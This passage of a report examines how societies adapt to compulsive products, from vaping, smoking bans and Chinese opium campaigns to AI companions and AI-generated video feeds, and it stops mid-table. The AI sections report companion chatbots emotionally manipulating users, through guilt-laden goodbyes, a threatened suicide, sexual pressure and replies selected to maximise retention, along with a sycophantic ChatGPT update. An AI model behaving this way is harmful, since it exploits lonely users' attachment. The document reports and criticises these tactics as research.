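The average student wanted to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram alone, even though they would have paid for everyone to quit. By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $59 a month to the average user, but its value was negative once the researchers counted its effect on non-users. An estimated 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

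These results come from students, who depend unusually on what their friends are doing. The amounts might be different for adults, or for a permanent shutdown instead of a four-week break. Some participants may also have liked the idea of an experiment in which the whole campus quit together. Still, the amounts changed sign when students considered leaving together instead of alone, and it would take a large bias to explain that.

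A collective trap differs from addiction, though a product can involve both. A warning or an app for limiting one's own use might help someone with a self-control problem, but neither keeps a person who quits from being left out. People need a way to leave together, which the Wait Until 8th pledge on smartphones offers on a small scale and a law can offer to a whole age group.

Temperance pledges may have worked partly because each neighbour who signed made it easier for others to refuse a drink. Quitting gambling machines mostly doesn't depend on other people quitting too. A Norwegian who stopped playing them lost very little by being the only one, so the government didn't have to solve a coordination problem when it removed the machines.

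### Products that fit no legal category

Regulators can often act only against products that the law already names. British bookmakers introduced virtual roulette in their shops as a form of betting, which kept it outside the limits for gambling machines. Electronic cigarettes, which produce a nicotine vapour instead of smoke, caused a similar problem in the United States.

E-cigarettes went on sale there around 2007. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, tried to block imports of them as unapproved drug-delivery devices. In December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not regulate them as medicines unless sellers marketed them as treatments. It could regulate them as tobacco products, because their nicotine came from tobacco. But the 2009 tobacco law gave the FDA immediate power over only a few products, such as cigarettes and chewing tobacco,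 and the agency had to issue a rule to cover any others. The rule covering e-cigarettes took effect in August 2016.

The share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2015. No federal minimum age applied to e-cigarettes during those years, although many states had set their own. The lack of a legal category for e-cigarettes doesn't explain all of the delay, since the FDA took more than five years to write its rule. In 2017, when it already had the legal power to act, it postponed the deadline for manufacturers to apply for approval.

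A later gap in the law closed faster. In 2021 the company behind Puff Bar, a popular e-cigarette brand, announced that its nicotine was synthetic. Because the nicotine didn't come from tobacco, the FDA's authority was again in doubt. Congress extended the law to nicotine from any source in March 2022, about a year later. By then a regulator was in place to explain the problem, and the existing law needed only a small change.

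### Youth vaping after Juul

Juul, a small e-cigarette that looked like a USB stick, went on sale in June 2015. It used nicotine salts, which made a high dose of nicotine less harsh to inhale, and came in flavours such as mango and mint. Its sales took off in 2017. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the federal government runs in schools, recorded what happened among high school students:

| Year | Used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days |
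|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% |
| 2022 | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 10.0% |
| 2024 | 7.8% |

The table omits 2021 because many students answered that year's survey at home during the pandemic, which makes the result hard to compare. Use more than doubled in two years and then fell by over 70 percent over the next five. Few of these students seem to have gone back to smoking, since cigarette use among high school students fell from 5.8 percent in 2019 to 1.7 percent in 2024.

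The response was fast largely because cigarettes had already led to the creation of the institutions it needed. The survey had begun in 1999 and had asked about e-cigarettes since 2011. When use jumped in 2018, officials knew within months, and the head of the FDA and the Surgeon General called it an epidemic before the end of the year. Americans had smoked cigarettes in large numbers for about 40 years before the government began regular national surveys of smoking. The FDA also already had inspectors who sent minors into shops to test whether staff would sell to them, and it could order products off the market without a new law.

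It is much harder to say which measure caused the fall. From August 2019 an outbreak of severe lung injuries sent about 2,800 people to hospital and killed 68. Juul stopped selling most of its flavours that autumn. In December Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, from 18 to 21. In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act against flavoured cartridges other than tobacco and menthol. The 2020 survey ran from January to March, so the pandemic can't explain the first and largest drop. But the other possible causes all occurred between the 2019 and 2020 surveys.

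The flavour rule alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because enforcement began in February, when the survey was already under way. The rule also exempted disposable e-cigarettes. Among high school students who vaped, the share using disposables rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020, so many switched. The lung injuries are a good candidate, since they were sudden and frightening, and many of the victims were young. Investigators traced most of the injuries to an additive in illicit cannabis cartridges, not to nicotine products like Juul. If fear of these injuries ended the craze, visible harm changed teenagers' behaviour quickly, even though they were partly mistaken about what had caused it.

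The institutions that made a fast response possible also need maintaining. In April 2025 the federal government laid off the staff of the CDC's smoking office, which had helped run the survey.

### Ireland's smoke-free law

On 29 March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all enclosed workplaces, including pubs and restaurants. Publicans campaigned against the ban and predicted that customers would ignore it. Because the change was sudden, it is easier to tell in Ireland than in the United States whether the law changed custom or followed it.

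Researchers from the International Tobacco Control project interviewed Irish smokers in the winter before the law and again about nine months after it took effect. They asked whether the smokers supported a total ban in different places:

| Irish smokers supporting a total ban in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs | 13% | 46% |

After Ireland banned smoking in pubs, the share of Irish smokers who had seen people smoking on their last pub visit fell from 98 to 5 percent. Smokers in the UK, which had no such law yet, reported much smaller changes, so a general shift in opinion across both countries can't explain the Irish results.

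Pubs are the best test, because nearly nine in ten Irish smokers didn't support a total ban there when it began. They obeyed it anyway, and within a year almost half of smokers supported it. Some may just have been making the best of a rule they couldn't change. Others probably found smoke-free pubs more pleasant, or going outside less trouble, than they had expected. The answers also depended on the wording of the question, as 83 percent of smokers called the law a good or very good thing, far more than supported a total ban in pubs.

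This is good evidence that a law can lead custom among the people it restricts, but it doesn't show that a government can impose any rule it likes. Most Irish adults didn't smoke, many of them wanted cleaner air, and Ireland had restricted smoking in places such as schools and cinemas since 1990. The ban was also easy to enforce, because everyone in a pub could see who was breaking it and the publican risked a fine. Smokers could comply without quitting, by stepping outside for a few minutes.

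### China's campaign against opium

China prohibited the sale of opium for smoking in 1729, with little effect. By 1906 it had millions of regular smokers and grew far more opium than it imported. In September of that year, an imperial edict gave the country ten years to stop growing and smoking opium. Local officials closed opium dens and registered smokers, who had to reduce their purchases each year unless they were over 60. Officials who smoked were supposed to quit within months or lose their posts. In 1907 Britain agreed to cut exports from India by a tenth of their former level each year, provided China reduced its own crop at the same rate.

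Official Chinese figures put the opium crop at about 35,000 tons in 1906 and 22,000 in 1908, a fall of 37 percent. Provincial officials had good reason to exaggerate their success, but British inspectors, whose government stood to lose money, confirmed much of the decline. In 1910 and 1911 the consul Alexander Hosie travelled through the main growing areas and found that Sichuan, previously the largest producer, had almost stopped growing opium. Legal imports from India ended in 1917.

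Few large countries have changed a habit so fast, and the campaign used a lot of force. Soldiers dug up poppies and killed farmers who resisted. After the revolution of 1911, some provincial authorities executed people for growing or smoking opium. But the campaign also had public support. Students, merchants and reformers saw opium as a cause of China's weakness and humiliation by foreign powers, and local societies held public burnings of pipes. Force and patriotic feeling grew together, and we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone.

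The success ended when central authority collapsed after 1916. Rival military commanders needed money to pay their armies, and some taxed farmland so heavily that farmers could pay only by growing opium. Within a few years farmers were growing poppies again across large areas, and people who had given up opium could easily find it. The Communist government ended mass opium smoking in the early 1950s with another campaign of arrests, public trials and executions, together with land reform and compulsory treatment. Heroin use began to spread in the 1980s, when the country opened its borders to trade.

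| | Youth vaping, United States | Opium smoking, China |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | about 2007; Juul in 2015 | 17th century |
| Mass use | about 2014; again in 2018 | mid-19th century |
| First public alarm | 2013 | by 1729 |
| First binding rule | 2016 (federal) | 1729 |
| Peak use | 2019 | about 1906, possibly matched in the 1930s |
| Lasting decline | 2020 | early 1950s |

Youth vaping took about six years to go from mass use to lasting decline, or two if Juul counts as a new product. Opium took about a century. China's opium problem might have seemed over in 1917, but it lasted more than thirty years longer.

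### Which accelerators have the best evidence

The strongest evidence is for restricting where people can use a product or removing it altogether. The evidence on the Irish ban includes a comparison with a neighbouring country, and slot machine use in Norway fell steeply when the state removed the machines. People used both products in public places, where inspectors could check compliance. The same approach is much less certain to work on something people use alone at home.

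Higher prices have also sped adaptation. Drinkers and smokers have cut back when prices rose and consumed more when prices fell, and illegal drugs provide some unusually clear tests. In Australia, the price of a pure dose of heroin rose by about 400 percent between 2000 and 2001, probably because the police had broken up major smuggling networks. Moore and Pacula report that opioid deaths fell and that the higher price persisted for several years. In California in 1995, federal agents disrupted the supply of chemicals for making methamphetamine. The price tripled and admissions for drug treatment fell by 35 percent, but the effects lasted only about four months, until suppliers adapted.

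Restricting the supply of a product can cause great harm if users switch to something more dangerous. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse, and many dependent users switched to heroin, which was cheaper and more dangerous. Restricting youth vaping could also have led teenagers to take up cigarettes, though surveys suggest that few did. Before limiting a product, a government therefore needs some idea of what the product's heaviest users will do instead.

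Visible harm ranks third because it fits many cases, but few of them separate its effect from other causes. Even the doctors who quit smoking early also had better information than their patients, and young people may have had other reasons to avoid cocaine. Harm that appears quickly seems to shorten the lag, but a government can do little to make it appear sooner except collect and publish the evidence.

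The evidence that existing regulators and regular surveys speed up adaptation comes mainly from youth vaping. They clearly shortened the time it took to notice the problem and begin to act. It is less certain that they also caused the later fall in use, because the lung injuries, the higher minimum age and the withdrawal of flavours all came within a few months of each other.

The evidence for voluntary campaigns is even weaker. The American temperance movement grew as drinking fell, but other things also discouraged drinking. Campaigns may matter most in collective traps, where people already want to leave and need only assurance that others will too. So far the evidence for that comes mostly from experiments on what students would accept, not from communities that have left a platform together.

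Severe coercion ranks last, even though China's first campaign worked quickly. The campaign suppressed opium growing across most of the country in about ten years, but the commanders who took over after 1916 brought it back within a few years.

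## AI companions and AI-generated feeds

Until recently, people made nearly everything that appeared in a feed, and the software only decided what to show next. AI systems can now also generate videos and hold conversations with users. There is much better evidence on how the conversations affect people than on how the videos do.

### Three roles for AI

AI can select existing content, generate new content, or adapt to one person in conversation. TikTok's recommender selects from videos that people uploaded. Video generators such as Google's Veo 3 produce new clips from a written prompt. An AI companion writes each reply in response to what its user has just typed, so the product differs from user to user.

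The term "AI-designed superstimulus" may not fit every AI companion or AI-generated feed. It implies that AI shaped the stimulus itself, by trying variations and keeping those that people responded to, and that people respond more strongly to the result than to the natural thing it imitates, as Tinbergen's songbirds did to the polka-dotted egg.

| Role | Did AI shape the stimulus? | Is the response stronger than to the real thing? |
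|---|---|---|
| Choosing content | No, people made the videos | Possibly, for the feed as a whole |
| Generating content | Partly, since people write the prompts and pick the results | No good evidence yet |
| Adapting in conversation | Yes, in at least one documented case | For some users, but not on average |

By this test, a companion app trained to keep its users talking comes closest to deserving the name. Two more powerful products are still hypothetical: a feed that generates video for a single viewer and adjusts each clip to that viewer's reaction to the last, and a companion that experiments on one user for months to learn what brings that person back. Current technology could probably support crude versions of both, but there is no public evidence that they would hold users better than existing products do.

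### A month with a relationship-seeking model

The most informative experiment on AI companionship, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly a chatbot's replies invited a relationship. The researchers recruited 3,534 adults in the UK and used a version of Meta's Llama model whose warmth they could adjust. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest in the user. Adding the pattern while the model was writing made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. They tested five strengths of the pattern, from −1 to +1.

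Of the participants, 2,028 talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also decided at random whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations.

| Measure, on a 0–100 scale | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
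|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Helpful | no difference |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6 points higher |
| Feeling understood | 10 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 6 points higher |

The warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagement because people tired of them and came to like the cold ones more. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over 19 sessions, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 points. The rise in the cold versions' ratings accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

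Attachment, by contrast, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, while people's sense of being understood declined. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. A month of talking to a warm version also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation did not.

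Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking. This is reasonable, though sadness at the end of a conversation isn't quite the urge that Robinson and Berridge describe. The schedule also fixed how much people used the model, so the experiment couldn't test whether anyone would use it more than they wanted to.

The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23 percent wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. Random noise alone could produce a share about this large, because two trends that can each go up or down divide people into four groups. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For warm versions combined with personal topics, which is closer to how people use companions, it was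 one more for every 11.

The month brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The warmth seems to have added nothing lasting, but this comparison can't show whether talking to an AI has an effect, since everyone in it was doing so. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the personal ones did no harm.

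Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Baerends' gulls chose absurdly large eggs, but people apparently want only so much friendliness from a machine. So a company can't keep making a companion more compelling just by making it warmer.

However, a company that tests for engagement would have no reason to go past the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to about +0.28, already slightly closer to the peak than to neutral.

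The Llama model was much less capable than today's models, and ten minutes a day is light use. The participants also represented the general population, while companion apps attract many lonely people. The effects could be larger among heavy users of newer systems, but nobody has run an equally good experiment on them.

### Hyper attachment

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that people form real attachments to AI companions. He looks for the four signs that psychologists use to identify a child's attachment to a parent: trying to stay close to the attachment figure, suffering when separated from it, turning to it for comfort, and feeling secure enough because of it to explore the rest of life. He finds evidence of all four among companion users, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative.

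He calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that other objects of attachment only partly share. A celebrity doesn't answer, a pet can't discuss a bad day at work, and a friend isn't always available or patient. An AI companion replies at any hour, seems to understand and rarely criticises. Users of Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

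Users' reactions to product changes give some evidence that the loss is real. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, its users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, and the reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users also said they would mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a beloved pet.

These results are better evidence that users become attached than that the attachment is "hyper". The active users of a companion app are the people it suits best, so their answers are weak evidence of how a typical person would respond. Even these users felt closer to family than to their companion, and rated a pet's death as worse than losing it. Companions clearly outdo brands, apps and game characters, but for most people they don't seem to outdo the close relationships they imitate. By the strict definition,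 then, they seem to be superstimuli only for a minority, though that minority may be large among the young. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 31 percent found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with human friends.

### Guilt at the goodbye

Attachment makes people want comfort from a companion. De Freitas thinks a companion can also make people feel responsible for looking after it. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One reply to a goodbye was "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described the companion grabbing the user's wrist. A user who leaves then has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to be in distress.

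When De Freitas and his colleagues tested these replies on members of the general public, people stayed in the conversation longer. But they stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and the pushier replies made them more inclined to give up the app. Guilt may therefore prolong a session but lead people to quit the app sooner, which is another case where more intensity isn't always better for the company.

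The same tactics appear in long relationships. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship without being asked. Some pressed users for sex, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

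Chat logs can't show whether anyone designed these replies. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may play a jealous lover without being instructed to. Whether the behaviour was designed matters for assigning blame, but a company that sees it in its own logs and leaves it in place has still made a choice. Some retention tactics are clearly deliberate. Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

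### Relief from loneliness

AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seems to have been mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of use, the relief recurred each day but did not build up.

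Other studies are less favourable. De Freitas describes one in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the people in the human group had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. But in a six-week study of a companion built to promote wellness, college students who used it felt better than students who didn't.

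The relief from loneliness is compatible with the lack of lasting benefit in the UK experiment. Warm versions in that experiment also improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but that advantage shrank over the month. A drink or a cigarette can also make someone feel better for an hour. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because 3 percent of Replika users in one survey reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what would have happened without the app, but a policy that suddenly removed companions could hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

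It is still unclear whether AI companions displace human company. De Freitas notes that the strongest studies to raise this concern, a four-week trial and a year-long survey, both lacked a comparison group that used no AI.

### Users who want to stop

Some people use AI companions more than they want to. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and found many of the usual signs of addiction, including failed attempts to quit. They describe three types: people absorbed in roleplaying stories, in a simulated friend or partner, or in asking endless questions. In all three, users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort.

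The young adults with AI partners in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reported similar struggles. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion, and five of the seven later went back. One woman said that staying away for a few days felt "like taking drugs". Another participant talked to her companion for about two hours a day at first, and eventually from waking until she fell asleep. But most of the 16 thought the relationship had done them good overall, and some left without difficulty once their exams were over or they were seeing more of their friends.

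Neither study can show how common the problem is, because both recruited people who had experiences of it to report. Some researchers dispute whether chatbot addiction is a disorder, arguing there is too little evidence of serious impairment. Researchers still lack an experiment like the one with time limits on social media, which would show how many ordinary users want to cut down and by how much.

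### Training for retention

Companies have already trained chatbots to keep users talking. In 2023 researchers at Chai, a companion app that now has about 4 million users, published their method. The chatbot wrote several possible replies to each message. A second model, trained on how earlier users behaved, predicted which reply was most likely to keep the conversation going, and the app sent that one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and retention rose by more than 30 percent.

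The Chai system applies the logic of TikTok's scoring formula to sentences. No human writer decides which replies will keep users chatting, so the phrase "AI-designed" fits the system better than it fits a recommender. But the system learned from users in general and didn't learn a separate strategy for each one.

The largest AI companies mostly train on people's judgments of individual replies. That can produce a milder version of the same problem, because even a single flattering reply is pleasant to read. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company said giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

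The UK experiment suggests that judgments from a first conversation overstate how much people will like a warm model a month later. Whether training on data from longer periods would correct this depends on what the company measures. The warm version loses most of its advantage if the company asks people after a month how much they enjoy the model, but attachment could keep it ahead if the company counts how many come back.

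AI researchers have paid little attention to threats to users' thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on the subject. A keyword search will have missed some relevant work, such as research on flattery, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

### AI-generated video

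In the autumn of 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of AI-generated video, Meta with Vibes and OpenAI with an app built around its Sora 2 model. OpenAI's app quickly became one of the most downloaded in the United States, but *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) already calls Sora 2 "now-defunct". Its end shows that an endless supply of generated clips was not enough to guarantee a lasting product. People had not necessarily tired of generated video, since such video is expensive to produce and Sora 2 was also the subject of disputes over copyright and the likenesses of dead celebrities.

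Generated video has done much better inside ordinary feeds. Li and Banks describe a one-minute clip with 186.5 million views, in which a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring but his partner leaves with a rich white cat. YouTube has built Google's video generator into its short-video service, and TikTok pays creators partly based on views, so a cheap clip that spreads can be profitable.

These incentives create a loop. A creator can generate and post dozens of versions of a story in an afternoon. The recommender promotes the versions that keep people watching, and other creators copy them. This process tends to select for videos that hold attention, although people still write the prompts and decide what to post. If a platform automated those steps too, it would have something close to the personal video feed, which is still hypothetical.

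Researchers don't know whether viewers find generated clips harder to stop watching than clips made by people. View counts can't show this, because they depend on how many people the recommender shows a clip to. Li and Banks plausibly suggest that the fast cuts and bright colours of generated videos make them hard to look away from, but they didn't measure this.

Pinterest has added filters for AI images, and TikTok labels some generated videos automatically. YouTube's chief executive called managing low-quality AI content a priority for 2026. Facebook treats such content like any other, on the theory that people who watch it want it, but the experiment on Twitter's ranking of political posts is a reason to doubt that.

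### From first products to first lawsuits

Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s, and people confided in it even though it understood nothing. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, the first companion with a mass audience, in China in 2014. It has had more than 660 million users, according to De Freitas. Replika followed in 2017 and Character.AI in 2022.

By spring 2025, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month and 13 percent used one daily. Many people who turn to AI for company don't use a dedicated companion app. In the UK experiment, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 68 percent of those had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

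The difference between a companion and an assistant may not matter much to users after a while. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk once a week to a chatbot with no special personality. By the third week, they were coming to see it much as they saw their own companion. The participants were inclined to form such relationships, but the result suggests that a law covering only products sold as companions would miss much of the use of chatbots as companions.

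In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people, one of the first official warnings about AI companions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. Other families then sued too. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, extending the litigation beyond companion apps.

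Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million Italian fine for Replika. Settlements compensate families and frighten other companies, but they don't establish what the law requires, and courts have yet to decide how far a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes.

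### Laws on companions

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, was the first of its kind in the United States. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has similar rules on suicide, requires reminders every three hours for users known to be minors, and lets injured users sue. An earlier version would also have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those of a slot machine, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Mills lists Connecticut as a third state with a law restricting AI companions.

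The reminders are unlikely to achieve much by themselves. Hwang and colleagues point out that people form these relationships even when fully aware that nobody is there. A reminder could still help by interrupting a long session.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter duties in draft rules on AI that imitates human personality. The draft required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave without obstruction. It also barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal. The provision on leaving directly addresses the guilt-laden goodbyes, which neither American law does.

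The two laws the EU is considering also cover companions. The proposed KIDS Act would apply to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, a chatbot also couldn't use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except for safety.

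Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the Act more narrowly, as allowing companionship but restricting the features that turn it into dependency. A provider would then have to predict when comfort becomes dependency. That point may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, and may become visible only after months.

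The best available evidence doesn't support the rule on memory, though its rationale is plausible. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a model that remembered them, and this had little effect on engagement or attachment. Participants found warm versions personal even when the model couldn't see their earlier conversations. The participants were adults, so children might respond differently. Roeingh points out that forgetting can also be harmful, because a chatbot that can't recall last night's suicidal message may miss its importance today. The rule's safety exception is meant to prevent that.

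The proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect adults as well. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, reports that users would have the right to switch off AI features that simulate a relationship to prolong use. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the Commission considered turning such attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

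A right to an off switch would be more useful for feeds and general assistants than for romantic companions. A feed still works with autoplay turned off, and someone who wants an assistant's help with a tax form may not want it to express affection. A romantic companion without the simulated relationship is hardly the same product, and anyone willing to turn the relationship off could also delete the app.

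Other governments are considering similar ideas. In July 2026 Representative Becca Balint introduced a bill in the US Congress that would keep minors away from chatbots with addictive features. The bill's definition of these features includes typing bubbles, avatars, memory and conversations of more than two hours (IANS, *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots*, 2026). Australia's government wants to ban chatbots that create "emotional intimacy", and critics have called the plan Orwellian, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

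### Shame and the word "slop"

Disapproval of AI partners has formed quickly. The young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed described feeling ashamed even while their relationships were going well. One had watched videos mocking people like her and read comments saying they used AI because no one loved them. A man in Brazil kept his relationship secret because, he said, "If you tell someone, they will say that you are crazy."

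It isn't clear that this shame reduces use. One participant's artist friends strongly opposed AI, so he lied to them and carried on. He once left his companion out of shame, but he was lonely without it and went back. Unlike smokers, people with AI partners can easily hide the habit when others disapprove. Many of these users had turned to AI because they had nobody to confide in, and keeping another secret may make them lonelier.

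The stigma could also fade. It is mainly about romance, and using a chatbot for advice or comfort is already common. A survey that Chen and Hiniker cite found that among Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15 percent regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. If that is right, many people who would laugh at this already know someone who does it. People may come to treat some uses as acceptable and others as embarrassing, as they did with alcohol, but it is too early to say which.

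Critics of AI-generated video call it "slop". People had used the word for lazy online content since about 2010, and in June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense that refers to AI. Li and Banks studied 516 Reddit posts and comments that contained the phrase "AI slop". The Reddit users objected to distorted bodies, senseless plots and cruelty to cartoon animals, though some found the videos funny. A search for an insult mostly finds critics, so the study doesn't show what most viewers think.

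The word does give people a short way to express contempt for a clip, and a custom of the kind Graham describes might begin that way. But it is an insult about poor quality more than excessive use. If generated videos become well made, the insult may no longer apply to them, even though they would be harder to stop watching.

### Six dates for AI companions and generated video

| | AI companions | AI-generated video feeds |
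|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2014 | 2025 |
| Mass use | about 2024 | 2025, within ordinary feeds |
| First public alarm | 2023 | 2025 |
| First binding rule | 2025 | |
| Peak use | | |
| Lasting decline | | |

The date for mass use of companions applies to the United States and Britain. XiaoIce had an enormous audience in China years earlier. New York's law counts as the first binding rule because Italy's 2023 order applied to a single company. On these dates, rules on companions came about a year after mass use, compared with about ten years for infinite-scroll feeds. However, the American laws require warnings and safety procedures and don't limit how long people can talk to companions.

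The table leaves out rules that only require AI-generated video to be labeled, such as those that took effect in China in September 2025, because labels don't restrict how much people watch. Laws on recommendations and autoplay will cover generated clips along with everything else in a feed.

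## The argument that AI will outrun social adaptation, premise by premise

In 2010 Graham worried that technology in general would produce addictive things faster than customs could form around them. AI makes the worry more pressing, because it may speed up the invention of new products without doing much to speed up the people who have to get used to them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

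1. Companies can still make products more compulsive than they are now.
2. AI shortens the time between one new compulsive product and the next.
3. Adaptation takes a minimum amount of time, which AI doesn't shorten to the same degree.
4. Customs and laws that people develop for one product don't carry over to the next.
5. So more untamed products will be in use at once.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If companies had run out of ways to make products more compulsive, AI couldn't sustain a faster supply of such products for long. If old customs worked on new products, a faster supply would matter much less. The rest of the argument compares how fast new compulsive products arrive with how fast societies adapt to them, and a simple formula can make that comparison precise.

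### The arithmetic

Little's law, a theorem about queues, can be used to work out how many customers a shop has on average. If ten people come in every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has 10 × 0.5, or five, customers at a time. The same rule works for compulsive technologies:

untamed products in use = new products per year × adaptation lag in years

Suppose a new compulsive product arrives every 20 years and a society takes 60 years to adapt to each one. At any time, there are then 60/20, or three, products it hasn't yet adapted to. If AI cuts the gap between products to two years and the society cuts its adaptation time to 15, that number rises to 15/2, or 7.5. The society adapts four times as fast but still falls behind, because products arrive ten times as fast. To get back to three, it would have to adapt in six years, which is about how long youth vaping took to go from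 mass use to lasting decline.

These figures assume a steady state, in which the arrival rate and the average lag are both stable. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* derives the formula for a limited period, then extends that period indefinitely, which works only if both averages approach fixed values. They may not do so here. If a society never adapts to some products, those products accumulate and the average lag keeps growing. The arrival rate won't settle either if AI keeps shortening the gap between products.

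The formula also leaves out the transition between steady states, which could be worse than either state. Suppose the gap suddenly falls from 20 years to two, new products have a lag of 15 years, and existing products keep theirs of 60. Fifteen years later, the society is dealing with 7.5 new products and, on average, 2.25 old ones, a total of nearly ten.

A faster supply of new products could itself lengthen the lag, because legislators and researchers can only attend to so much. Suppose products arrive at random and a society deals with them one at a time, as in the standard model of a queue with one clerk. If each product needed ten years of attention on average, and one arrived every 20 years on average, the average lag including waiting time would be 20 years. With an arrival every 11 years it would be 110 years, and with one every ten years or less the backlog would grow forever. Real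 governments can work on several products at once, and the EU's current proposals cover feeds, AI companions and gambling-like features of video games together. But the example shows how a modest increase in arrivals could overwhelm institutions that are already busy.

### Have lags become shorter?

Here are the six dates for every case, in order of mass use:

| | First sale | Mass use | First public alarm | First binding rule | Peak use | Lasting decline |
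|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin, England | 1690 | 1720s | 1721 | 1729 | 1743 | 1752 |
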